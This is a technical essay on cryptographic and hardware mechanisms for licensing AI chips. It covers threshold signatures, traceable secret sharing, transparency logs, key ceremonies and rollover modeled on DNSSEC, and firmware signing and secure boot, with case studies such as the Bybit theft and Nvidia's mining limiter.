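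*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the scheme for relying on a central combiner and tracer. A dishonest combiner can reveal who signed but can't frame anyone. The tracer is the bigger worry, since it could refuse to identify who signed a license when the signers are its allies. Boneh and Komlo suggest that several parties could hold shares of the tracing key, though a large enough group of them could still block an investigation.

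Privacy makes the signature larger. With five keyholders, the simpler of the two efficient versions needs a public key of 14 curve points and a signature of 9 points and 15 numbers. At 33 bytes per point and 32 bytes per number, that is 462 bytes on the chip and 777 bytes per license, compared with 165 and 192 for a plain 3-of-5 list. The plain list identifies the signers equally well, so a designer who cares only about exposing collusion should choose it. With either method, nobody can trace a license that only the conspirators ever see.

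### Finding out who sold a share

A keyholder might also sell its share to an outsider. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises $100 for each share of somebody's secret. Each seller runs its share through a function that the buyer supplies, which might encrypt the share or strip out identifying details, and sends only the output. The buyer's program recovers the secret from enough of these outputs.

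With Shamir's scheme, keyholders can sell their shares without legal risk, even if the police seize everything the buyer has. The dealer knows all the shares and could have produced the seized data itself, so the data can't prove that any keyholder sold a share. Goyal and colleagues therefore give each keyholder a two-part share. The first part is a secret that the dealer doesn't know, which prevents a dishonest dealer from fabricating evidence. The second is a share of a secret that only the dealer knows, which lets the dealer trace a leak. The tracing procedure uses the buyer's functions, the submitted data, the buyer's program and the dealer's records to identify a seller and produce evidence that a judge can check.

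This kind of tracing fits chip licensing poorly. The security proof requires a threshold of at least four, which excludes a 3-of-5 rule. Investigators also have to obtain the data that the sellers submitted, for instance from a buyer who was secretly working for the investigators. The proof doesn't cover sellers who compute the secret jointly with the buyer. If the keyholders generated their key together, there is no dealer to do the tracing. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that tracing becomes meaningless once enough keyholders meet and pool their shares, since they can then recover the secret without a buyer.

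Investigators might instead seize a reconstruction box, a program in which some keyholders have hidden their shares. It reveals the secret once a buyer supplies the rest. Investigators can test the box with dummy shares and study its answers. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, show that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and they offer stronger ones. But Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. A box may also use published data to recognize and reject dummy shares, since the dealer never issued them. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TSS-PV*, describe this conflict between tracing and public verification. A box could use the numbers published for Feldman's check for this, even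 though they protect keyholders from a bad dealer.

A box that signs licenses is even harder to trace to its builders. A BLS key has only one valid signature for each license, so a box containing the rebuilt key produces the same signatures no matter who built it.

Leaked decryption keys are easier to trace. With newer threshold decryption schemes, testing an illicit decoder can identify at least one of the keyholders who built it (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry 2026). Under model locking, however, conspirators would only have to decrypt one model's weights, and could give the customer those weights instead of a decoder.

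### Rewarding the conspirator who talks

Secret sharing with snitching is designed to make conspirators afraid of each other. Before receiving shares of a secret, the keyholders lock deposits in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. If anyone proves to the contract that a keyholder helped recover the secret before an agreed time, that keyholder loses its deposit. The contract could pay the informer part of the deposit.

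Collusion is hard to prove. The dealer could sign every share, so that holding someone else's signed share would be evidence of it. But a conspirator could remove the signature before passing the share on, or the group could use multi-party computation to recover the secret without anyone seeing another's share. A dishonest dealer could also frame innocent keyholders.

Dziembowski and colleagues prevent this by requiring a huge number of hash computations to recover the secret. A single computer does them quickly, while multi-party computation is orders of magnitude slower. At least one conspirator therefore has to compute the hashes on its own machine, and the record of what it hashed is proof of collusion. If the conspirators recover the secret only some of the time, one of them can get another punished with about the same probability as recovery. An honest keyholder is safe from false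 accusations even if the dealer and all the other keyholders conspire against it.

When the dealer shares the secret, the honest participants also have to compute hashes jointly, 5² × 256 = 6,400 of them for five keyholders and a 256-bit hash. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement and extended the protection to cover conspirators who use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. Smart contracts can recruit conspirators as well as punish them, and Bormet, Othman and Wagner (2026) describe one that pays keyholders to reveal their decryption shares.

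Both snitching schemes fail if one party, or a group whose members fully trust each other, controls m shares. Three keyholders that answer to the same government would have nobody to inform on them. Even a group with less mutual trust can reduce the risk of exposure by sending all its data to one trusted member, who is then the only one able to inform on the rest.

Snitching also assumes that the secret will eventually be recovered, because a proof is no longer evidence of collusion after a legitimate recovery. The decryption key for a locked model meets this assumption, since the keyholders release it when they approve deployment. A licensing key does not, because keyholders repeatedly sign with their shares and never intend to recover the key. Conspirators could also sign without recovering it, so they would not have to perform the hashes that produce the evidence.

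### Accepting only published licenses

A chip could refuse any license that comes without proof of publication, an option Buterin included in his proposal for fleet-wide licenses. The chip could use a hash tree to check this proof. Web browsers use public logs in a similar way to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

1. The keyholders sign a license for the chip's nonce and send it to a log operator.
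2. The operator adds the license to a hash tree of all licenses so far, publishes the tree and signs its new root.
3. The chip's owner loads the license, the signed root, and the hashes that connect them.
4. The chip checks the keyholders' signatures, recomputes the root and checks the operator's signature, using a public key stored at the factory.

If a million chips each received a license every week for five years, the log would hold 261 million entries. The proof for one entry would need 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

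The operator's signature shows that the operator issued the root, but an offline chip can't tell whether anyone else has seen it. A colluding operator could build a second tree that included the secret license and show its root only to that chip, while the public log looked normal. To make this harder, the chip could also require signatures from three of five independent witnesses. Each witness would sign a root only if it extended the previous one, and would publish every root it signed. Keeping a root secret would then require three dishonest witnesses as well as the operator and the three keyholders. The extra signatures would add 192 bytes to the license.

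A blockchain could replace the operator and the witnesses, but the chip would have to check that the network had accepted the entry. On a network where validators approve blocks by signing them, the chip needs a current list of validators. After a year in storage, it would have to work through every change to that list since it was last switched on. Former validators with no money left at stake could also sign a false history and send it to the chip. A zero-knowledge proof could shorten the check, but the chip would still need a trusted starting point.

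The chip can check that a log entry is recent without a clock. Because it has only just generated its nonce, the license, the entry and the signed root must all be newer than its request. A fleet-wide license contains no nonce from the chip, so that design still needs a trusted clock. Under either design, an offline chip can't reliably use the log to detect that the keyholders have withdrawn a license, because its owner can keep newer roots from reaching it.

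Publication also helps only if somebody can recognize an improper license. If every request goes to all five keyholders, the two left out of the collusion can search the log for nonces they never received. The log could then list random nonces instead of the names of companies and data centers, although outsiders would still see how many licenses the keyholders issued. But an unknown nonce wouldn't reveal which chip it came from or where that chip was.

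If the same keyholders can sign new firmware, three conspirators could issue an update that removes the log check from their customer's chips, unless the check is in a part of the device that updates cannot change.

### Modules that count signatures

Another approach is to keep each share in a hardware security module that never releases it and records every signature it helps make. Three conspirators could then sign a secret license only by using their modules, and each module would count one more signature than the official records show.

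An auditor needs to inspect only n − m + 1 of the modules, because any group of that size must include at least one conspirator's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that means three modules. A keyholder could claim that its module had broken and the records were lost, so the rules would have to treat a missing module as a reason to investigate.

A dishonest module manufacturer could leave a way to read out the shares or sign without raising the counter. If all five modules came from that manufacturer, one hidden flaw would defeat the arrangement. Buying from different manufacturers reduces this risk but doesn't protect against the keyholders. Each keeps its module in its own building, and a state with a good laboratory might extract its share without leaving a record. The modules also have to generate the shares internally, because a keyholder that loaded its share from a file could have kept a copy.

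### When enough keyholders are willing

Even if all these protections work, three of the five keyholders can license a training run that the rules forbid. They use their modules, put their names on the license and publish it. The chips run because the signature check can't distinguish this license from one that honest keyholders would issue for a permitted run. Cryptography can make such a conspiracy harder to organize or hide, but any three keyholders can still issue a license under the m-of-n rule.

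If three of five keyholders collude to license a workload, the other two may learn within hours who signed. But blocking a renewal takes three refusals, so they can't stop the colluders from renewing the license every week. The two could ask a government to send inspectors or cut off the data center's electricity, but this might achieve little if that government is one of the colluders.

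## Managing the keys over the life of a chip

Petrie plans for chips that stay in use for about five years, but the licensing key has to last longer. If the public key is part of the chip's wiring, the keyholders must create it before production starts. A factory might then make the same chip for two years, so the last one sold would still need licenses seven years after the first was sold. In that time the keyholders' staff will change, hardware will fail, and a participating government may leave.

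### How the internet guards its root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can reject forged answers. The resolver checks a chain of signatures that ends at the root key, a single public key it stores in advance. A licensed chip would store its keyholders' public key in much the same way.

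An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, guards the root private key and publishes its rules under the name IANA. It keeps complete copies of the key, rather than shares, in hardware security modules at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven crypto officers to activate a module and to stay while it is active. Each site has different officers, who must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, the affiliate or Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and it takes five of them to recover it.

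Because the module enforces the 3-of-7 rule, someone who broke into the module could sign without any officers. The root key is therefore a better precedent for ceremonies than for threshold signatures.

Ceremonies usually take place four times a year. The officers' cards stay on site in safe deposit boxes. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), a box opens only with both the officer's key and a guard key held by the ceremony administrator, who can't enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. The officers insert their cards one at a time. The public policy gives the PIN for every card as 11223344, so the security comes from the boxes, the doors and the witnesses. The module then signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. Anyone can find the scripts, audit logs, photographs and independent auditors' reports through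 IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page.

People are replaced more often than keys. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list of past and planned ceremonies, shows 14 replacements among 21 positions between May 2022 and November 2025. A departing officer hands over a box key and keeps nothing that could activate a module.

The list also shows that during the pandemic, the April 2020 ceremony covered three quarters at once, and the next one took place in February 2021. Chip keyholders could likewise sign numbered licenses in advance, but not licenses tied to nonces.

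### A ceremony for a licensing key

Petrie recommends certified security modules, physical access controls and encrypted backups in several places, but doesn't describe a ceremony. A ceremony adapted from IANA's rules could go as follows.

1. The keyholders, auditors and chip maker publish a script.
2. A security module generates the key. For a threshold key, each keyholder's module takes part in distributed key generation.
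3. Everyone present records a hash of the public key.
4. The keyholders sign a trial license, and an outsider verifies it. This proves that they hold the matching private key.
5. Staff make the backups, seal them in numbered tamper-evident bags and carry them to other sites. IANA doesn't put a key into use until every backup has arrived. If anyone loses track of a package on the way, it treats the key as compromised.
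6. The chip maker adds the public key to the design, and the auditors compare the key in the finished layout with the recorded hash.

The order of these steps matters more for chips than for DNSSEC. If a key fails one of them, IANA can discard it, but a chip maker that discovered the failure after production would have to discard the chips as well.

The security modules can also become obsolete before the chips do. IANA generated a root key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the modules had reached the end of their life, according to ICANN slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. ICANN explains that upgrading to new modules required a new key. Chip keyholders couldn't replace a key that is hard-wired into the chips, so they need modules that can transfer the key, or its shares, to replacement modules from another manufacturer.

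### Backups against loss, secrecy against theft

If every copy of a licensing key is lost, the chips stop working permanently once their allowances run out. The table compares four ways of storing the key, assuming each site has a 2% chance of losing what it holds and a separate 2% chance of having it stolen.

| What the sites store | Key lost | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at one site | 2% | 2% |
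| A full copy at each of three sites | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Three shares, any two recover the key | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, any three recover the key | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Splitting a key into shares reduces the risks of both theft and loss, provided that the sites fail independently. IANA keeps two encrypted backups of the root key at each site and splits the key that decrypts them among seven recovery holders, who must prove once a year that they still have their shares. To use a backup, a thief would need to steal it and collect five shares. If three holders lost their shares, the backups would be unreadable, but the hardware security modules could still sign.

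### Refreshing the shares

A thief who steals one share this year and two more over the next three years can rebuild a 3-of-5 key. The keyholders can prevent this by replacing all their shares without changing the key, a technique called proactive secret sharing.

1. Each keyholder picks a random polynomial of degree 2 whose value at x = 0 is 0.
2. It privately sends every other keyholder one point on the polynomial and publishes the numbers for Feldman's check. The number for the constant term must be 1, because 8⁰ = 1, so nobody can secretly change the key.
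3. Each keyholder adds the points it now has, including its own, to its old share, and deletes the old share.

In the toy example the key is 7, modulo 17. Suppose the five polynomials add up to 4x + 2x².

| Keyholder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 13 |

With the new shares, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 get 3 × 4 − 3 × 15 + 6 = −27, which is again 7 modulo 17. A thief who combines the old shares of keyholders 1 and 2 with the new share of keyholder 3 gets 45 − 48 + 6 = 3 instead of 7.

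If each keyholder has a 5% chance per year of having their share stolen and the shares are never refreshed, the risk that thieves collect the three shares they need is 8% over five years. With a refresh every year, they would have to collect all three in the same year, and the risk falls to about 0.6%. Quarterly refreshes lower it to 0.04%. These figures assume that each refresh also finds and removes the thief, because an intruder who is still in a keyholder's computer can copy the new share.

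Refreshing makes backups harder to manage. A backup share in a distant vault doesn't work with the refreshed shares, so someone has to replace it after every refresh. They also have to destroy the old share, because three forgotten backups from the same year would still be enough to rebuild the key.

### Moving the key to new holders

The keyholders can also hand the key to a different group, which is called resharing. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their new shares by the usual weights and get 12, 6 and 6, modulo 17. The key is the sum of these numbers, 24, which reduces to 7. Each keyholder keeps its number secret and splits it among the new holders with a fresh polynomial. Each new holder adds up the three points it receives, and the total is its share of the key.

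The new group can have a different size and threshold, such as 4-of-7. Its members can use the published numbers to confirm that their shares belong to the old public key, 72. Because the public key stays the same, the chips don't need to change.

However, resharing does not invalidate the old shares. The original shares 15, 16 and 10 still combine to give 7, which is still the private key. Suppose five governments start a 3-of-5 scheme and three of them leave, one at a time, over six years. After each departure, the others reshare the key with a replacement. If the three that left kept their original shares, they can together license every chip, although they are no longer part of the scheme.

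Security modules that delete old shares reduce this danger, but the remaining members would have to trust a module in the former member's building. Only a new key pair removes the former holders' power completely, and the chips must then accept a new public key.

### How DNSSEC replaces its root key

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that DNSSEC's root key changed on October 11, 2026, for only the second time. Most of the dates below come from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and the ceremony dates come from IANA's list of ceremonies.

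| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| IANA generates the new key | April 26, 2024 |
| IANA publishes it next to the old one | January 11, 2025 |
| Resolvers begin to trust it | February 10, 2025 |
| The new key starts signing | October 11, 2026 |
| IANA revokes the old key | January 11, 2027 (planned) |
| IANA removes the old key from the root zone | March 22, 2027 (planned) |
| A ceremony deletes the old private key | April 29, 2027 (planned) |

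Resolvers can learn the new key automatically. The old key signs the new one, and a resolver trusts the new key only after seeing it for at least 30 days. A thief with the old private key could introduce a false successor, but would have to keep sending it to the resolver for that whole period.

In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went ahead as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

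DNS root keys have stayed in use much longer than intended. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives their nominal life as five years, and IANA now aims to change them every three years. The first two keys each signed for about eight years. ICANN postponed the first change by a year because of confusing signals in the root server system, according to its *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018). The pandemic and the new security modules delayed the second change. A chip scheme that planned to change its keys every year would probably run late too.

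DNS resolver operators want the genuine key because they gain nothing from accepting forged answers. But a chip owner who has bought a stolen licensing key wants to keep using it and won't load any message that retires it. A key change therefore protects only the chips that receive it before someone with the stolen key gets hold of them.

### When the public key is part of the wiring

Neither attackers nor keyholders can change a hard-wired public key, so a stolen private key keeps working for the life of the chips. The keyholders could refuse to sign, but this would stop only chip owners who don't have the stolen key.

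Using a separate key for each batch of chips, as Petrie recommends, limits the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips share 20 keys equally, each stolen key exposes 50,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips could in under five days match Belfield's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, though a thief would first have to get hold of the whole batch. Batches of 10,000 would need 100 keys, and each new key requires a mask change. The keyholders would also have to store the private keys separately, because anyone who broke into a module containing all 100 could license every chip.

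The factory could instead wire several public keys into each chip and have the keyholders use them one after another. There are two ways to switch. In one, the first license signed with the next key blows a fuse that retires the previous key. This keeps the chips usable if the keyholders lose the current key, but a stolen spare key works from the day the chip is made. In the other, the chip changes keys after a fixed number of licenses, such as 52 weekly ones. A stolen key then works for at most a year on each chip, if the chip limits the allowance in a single license. But if the keyholders lose the current key, the chip can never reach the next one.

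Petrie's firmware design puts the regulator's public key in the firmware, where an update can replace it. The owner still has to install the update, and whoever controls the chip maker's firmware key could insert a false licensing key.

| | If a thief steals the current key | If the keyholders lose it | Who could insert a false key later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard-wired key | Exposes every chip | Every chip stops | Nobody |
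| One hard-wired key per batch | Exposes one batch | One batch stops | Nobody |
| Hard-wired spares, switched by a license | Exposes chips that haven't switched | Chips move to the next key | Nobody, but a thief could steal a spare |
| Key in updatable firmware | Exposes chips without the update | An update installs a new key | Whoever can sign firmware |

For security blocks, the best compromise may be batch keys plus one spare key that a separate group of custodians keeps offline. For a guarantee processor, an updatable list of keyholders is more practical.

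Retiring a key is simpler for DNSSEC than for chips. IANA moves a replaced key to expired status after 30 days, destroys it at each site's next ceremony and doesn't allow an archive copy. If chip keyholders destroyed a licensing key, every chip that still depended on it would stop when its allowance ran out. The keyholders would therefore have to either announce a retirement date well in advance or guard the old key for as long as anyone used those chips.

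### The Bybit theft

Good key management wouldn't have prevented the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without stealing any of the signers' keys, whereas the Ronin thief had to take over enough validators to approve the withdrawals. Bybit kept the coins in a multisignature wallet, and its signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the page.

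1. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets.
2. The altered page displayed this transfer but sent a different request to the signers' hardware devices.
3. The devices showed the request in a form that was hard for a person to interpret, and enough signers approved it.
4. The approved request replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers.
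5. The attackers used the new program to empty the wallet.

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. A higher threshold would probably not have helped, because the additional signers would have looked at the same false page.

Keyholders who sign rule updates as well as licenses face the same risk. A keyholder's computer might show a one-week license for 1,000 chips while the signing device signs an update that replaces the list of keyholders. If the device displays only a hash of what it signs, the keyholder can't tell from the display which of the two it is.

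### What each license signer has to check

To avoid repeating Bybit's mistake, each keyholder needs to work out what a message would do without relying on the party that prepared it.

Keyholders can use one key for licenses and another for rule updates, and the chips can refuse a message signed with the wrong key. IANA similarly lets the root key sign only the root zone's set of keys, except for signatures that prove possession of the key. If a screen showed keyholders false information while they were signing with the license key, they could be tricked into approving a bad license but not into replacing the firmware.

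To check which chips a license would cover, a keyholder can compare the device IDs in the request with its own register of chips and owners. Nonces are harder to check because they don't identify a chip, so a smuggler could slip a stolen chip's nonces into an honest company's request. The chip could sign its requests, but that would put a secret back on the chip. Without signed requests, a keyholder can only limit the number of nonces, so that a company with 1,000 registered chips gets licenses for no more than 1,000.

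The signing device should read the amount of work allowed from the message it is asked to sign and reject anything above a preset limit. If the license covers a particular workload, the keyholder should get the workload's description directly from the developer, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the license.

IANA requires proof that the keys it signs come from Verisign, either through a link to the previous set of keys or by separately identifying Verisign's representatives. License signers could similarly confirm with the applicant that it made each large request, using a channel that the licensing software doesn't control.

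The keyholders' checking systems also have to differ. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no more than two keyholders should share a system, because an attacker who altered one used by three could trick them into approving a license. Five keyholders therefore need at least three systems. If each had its own, the attacker would have to alter three.

The software that signs individual licenses for approved owners should run in each keyholder's own security module and reject any request outside the limits people have set. An auditor could test the arrangement by occasionally sending a harmless request whose displayed text doesn't match its contents and counting how many keyholders refuse to sign.

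## Firmware flaws and stolen signing keys

Keyholders can't control a chip that no longer checks for their signatures, even if they review every request. Petrie's firmware design depends on owners being unable to load altered firmware, and a chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed.

### One firmware key against five license keys

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the key that signs firmware gives its holder at least as much power as three license keys. Petrie mentions that an outsider could steal it, or could get an employee of the chip maker to add a back door to the firmware or create a modified version. A government could also order a company in its jurisdiction to sign. A scheme with keyholders in five countries would then depend on the country where the chip maker is based.

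Suppose that each of the five license keys has a 5% chance of compromise, as in the earlier examples, and that the firmware key has the same chance. The chance that someone can run chips without authorization is then

1 − 0.95 × 0.99884 ≈ 5.1%,

compared with 0.12% for the license keys alone. Changing the license rule to 4-of-5 lowers the total only to 5.0%. A chip maker that alone signs firmware is in effect a 1-of-1 authority over the whole scheme. It may well guard its key better than this, but it would have to get the risk down to about 0.12% before the license keys became an equal danger.

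### Secure boot

The main defense against altered firmware is secure boot, which usually works as follows.

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. This program hashes the firmware and checks the maker's signature on it, using a public key that the owner can't replace.
3. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and may check further pieces of firmware in the same way. Otherwise the chip doesn't start.

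Nvidia's H100 appears to have this protection. Petrie cites a product brief in which a separate device authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot. The device also provides rollback protection and can revoke signing keys.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licensing as closely related to secure boot, but leaves open whether existing secure boot implementations are good enough to protect a license check. Engineers mostly designed chip security to protect users from intruders, but with licensing the user may be the attacker, and has physical access to the chip for years.

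Secure boot also doesn't detect flaws in firmware. If the maker signs a version with a programming error that lets owners bypass the license check, the chip will still run it because the signature is genuine.

### Old firmware and the minimum version

An owner could avoid licensing without forging anything by installing genuine firmware that predates the license check. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number in memory where the number can only increase, and it will not start any older version.

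Suppose that version 10 introduces licensing but has a flaw that lets owners avoid it, and version 11 fixes the flaw.

| Minimum stored on the chip | Version 9, no licensing | Version 10, flawed | Version 11, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| 10 | Refused | Starts | Starts |
| 11 | Refused | Refused | Starts |

An owner who installs version 11 can still return to version 10 and exploit its flaw until the minimum allowed version rises to 11. If a chip's minimum is never raised, the flaw stays usable indefinitely. But raising the minimum is irreversible, so operators could not go back if version 11 made training runs crash. A careful maker would want to test version 11 before raising the minimum, and the flaw would stay open in the meantime.

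Petrie would set the minimum at the factory for new chips. For chips already sold, he suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment in future export decisions. This could work for a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but a warranty condition wouldn't affect a smuggler, who has no warranty.

Honest operators can also leave chips unpatched. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a company asked whether a patch was mandatory for GPU servers on a financial customer's isolated network. The flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in the driver, which is the host computer's software for controlling the GPU.

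### Attestation

Attestation, the signed reporting that can prove a chip has used its licenses, can also show regulators which chips are up to date. The chip hashes its firmware as it starts and reports the hash along with the minimum firmware version it will accept. If the regulator supplies a nonce for each report, an owner can't pass off an old report as current. Petrie wants the report to include the minimum because a chip running version 11 might still accept a downgrade to version 10.

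A regulator could then refuse licenses to chips that still accept flawed firmware. This puts pressure on owners who need licenses, but not on owners whose chips already run without them. Those owners would have no reason to send a report. Missing reports could prompt an inspection, although broken chips and chips in storage don't send reports either.

The report is also only as reliable as the part of the chip that produces it. If the firmware measured itself, a subverted version could report a false measurement, so an earlier, better protected stage has to measure it.

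Outsiders can't easily check how well any of this works on current chips. Petrie inferred the H100's protections from a few lines in the product brief and didn't know whether the chip's reports include the minimum version. Petrie and Aarne note that the security code on Nvidia's GPU processors appears to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. A regulator would still need to see the specification to know whether it covers attacks by the chip's owner.

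### How Nvidia's mining limiter lost its effect

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers do with GPUs they own. In February 2021, it announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that software for the new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers.

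Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 combined changes to the hardware, the firmware and the driver, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. In March, Nvidia released a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by accident and withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that a later driver restored the limit. Miners who had kept the earlier driver had little reason to install the new one.

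Nvidia next put the limiter on newly made cards of three other models. Cards that customers had already bought kept their full speed, according to Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. In 2022, Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* relayed a claim by NiceHash, which makes mining software, that such software could now fully or 90% unlock every card in the series. Users later reported that Nvidia's newer drivers had dropped the limiter, according to *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs*.

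The mining software is a weak precedent for licensing because the limiter had to recognize one kind of work among many. A license check stops all work, so Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build. The accidental driver release is a better precedent because the company removed its own restriction within weeks, with no attacker involved.

### The theft of Nvidia's certificates

In February 2022, intruders broke into Nvidia's systems, stole employee credentials and proprietary information, and began leaking them online, as the company confirmed in FOX Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. Among the files leaked by the hacking group LAPSUS$ were two of Nvidia's certificates for signing software. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them, according to IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows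 detection*.

The leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for signing drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. They were for Windows software, and the reports don't mention the theft of any key that signs GPU firmware. But the case shows that a major chip maker can lose signing keys, and that an expiry date is useless if the device checking the signature ignores it. An offline chip without a trusted clock can't enforce an expiry date, so the maker would have to revoke a stolen key with an update.

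Even a planned replacement of a signing key can take months, while a maker whose key had just leaked would want to finish in days. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* (2026) describes a planned change for the BlueField-2, a network card for data centers. From February 2026, NVIDIA would sign all new releases under a certificate authority that Microsoft set up in 2023, replacing one from 2011. Operators had to update their servers to recognize the new authority by late June, or the card's startup code might fail to load.

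### Recent flaws in Nvidia firmware

Some published flaws in data-center firmware affect protections that a license check would rely on, though none have involved license checks themselves, since no AI chip has them. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* describes a configuration error in firmware for systems with Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations that include the H100 and B200. The error might have let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access, which engineers use for testing. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) listed a flaw in a microcontroller in Nvidia's B300 systems, for which a patch was available.

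The first flaw is rated medium (4.2 out of 10) and the second low, and both records list denial of service as the likely result. The ratings may understate how much such flaws would matter for licensing, because scores are lower when an attacker needs local access or special privileges, and a chip's owner has both.

The DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, has had more serious flaws. The UAE Cyber Security Council rated one critical, in an advisory on the website of Abu Dhabi's financial center, ADGM, because it let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip. In August 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), which gave a score of 8.2 out of 10 to another flaw that might have let a privileged attacker run code through the system firmware. Neither notice concerns a data-center GPU.

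### Letting the keyholders sign firmware

The chip could require firmware to be signed by license keyholders as well as the maker, much like the k-of-n rule that Petrie and Aarne propose for updates to a guarantee processor. The table again uses an assumed 5% chance of compromise for the maker and for each of five keyholders, and a 5% chance that each keyholder is absent when a patch is ready. Licenses require signatures from three of the five keyholders.

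| Signatures on each firmware release | Chips can run without authorization | Absent keyholders block a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Maker alone | 5.1% | Never |
| Maker and one keyholder | 1.2% | 0.00003% |
| Maker and two keyholders | 0.22% | 0.003% |
| Maker and three keyholders | 0.12% | 0.12% |

If firmware must be signed by three keyholders, false firmware adds no risk beyond that of false licenses, because anyone with three keys could already issue licenses. Requiring two keyholders gives most of the benefit and makes patches easier to approve.

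Reviewing a release probably causes more delay than waiting for absent keyholders. If the keyholders only confirm with the maker that a release is genuine, they can sign within hours, and this is enough to stop a thief who has the maker's key. To catch a dishonest insider or a programming error, they would have to read the source code, build the firmware themselves and compare the hashes, which could take weeks. For an urgent patch, they could sign once they had confirmed its origin and review the code afterward. If they then found a back door, it would remain usable until the minimum firmware version had been raised on every chip.

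Letting the maker sign emergency patches alone would be faster, but a thief with the maker's key could then label any release an emergency. Requiring keyholders to co-sign also lets them block patches. If a patch needs three keyholders' signatures, three that refuse can leave a known flaw open on every chip, and a government secretly exploiting the flaw would have a motive to refuse.

The delay would matter less if the keyholders had to approve only the code that checks licenses. That may be hard to arrange on current GPUs. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processors, some of which power a management processor with access to everything on the GPU. Its firmware could interfere with a license check elsewhere on the chip, so the keyholders would have to approve that firmware too. Enforcing the licenses on a separate guarantee processor avoids much of this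 problem, because the chip maker could patch the GPU without the keyholders, who would approve only changes to the guarantee processor.

### Fixed hardware and open designs

Petrie's security blocks have no firmware, so a stolen firmware key is useless against them, but nobody can patch a design error in them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that short product cycles would limit the damage, since owners replace AI chips after about three years and the next generation can fix known flaws. But a smuggler would have a strong incentive to keep flawed chips running. Owners may also be able to reverse hardware settings that makers consider permanent. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reported in November 2026 that a researcher had restored memory and computing units that Nvidia had disabled at the factory.

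A compromise is to fix only the first step of secure boot in hardware and leave the license check in firmware. The fixed part would check the signatures on new firmware and enforce the minimum version. Co-signature, like any binding rule about updates, needs such a part anyway. Co-signature would therefore probably have to wait for new chips, since the startup code in existing chips accepts the maker's signature alone.

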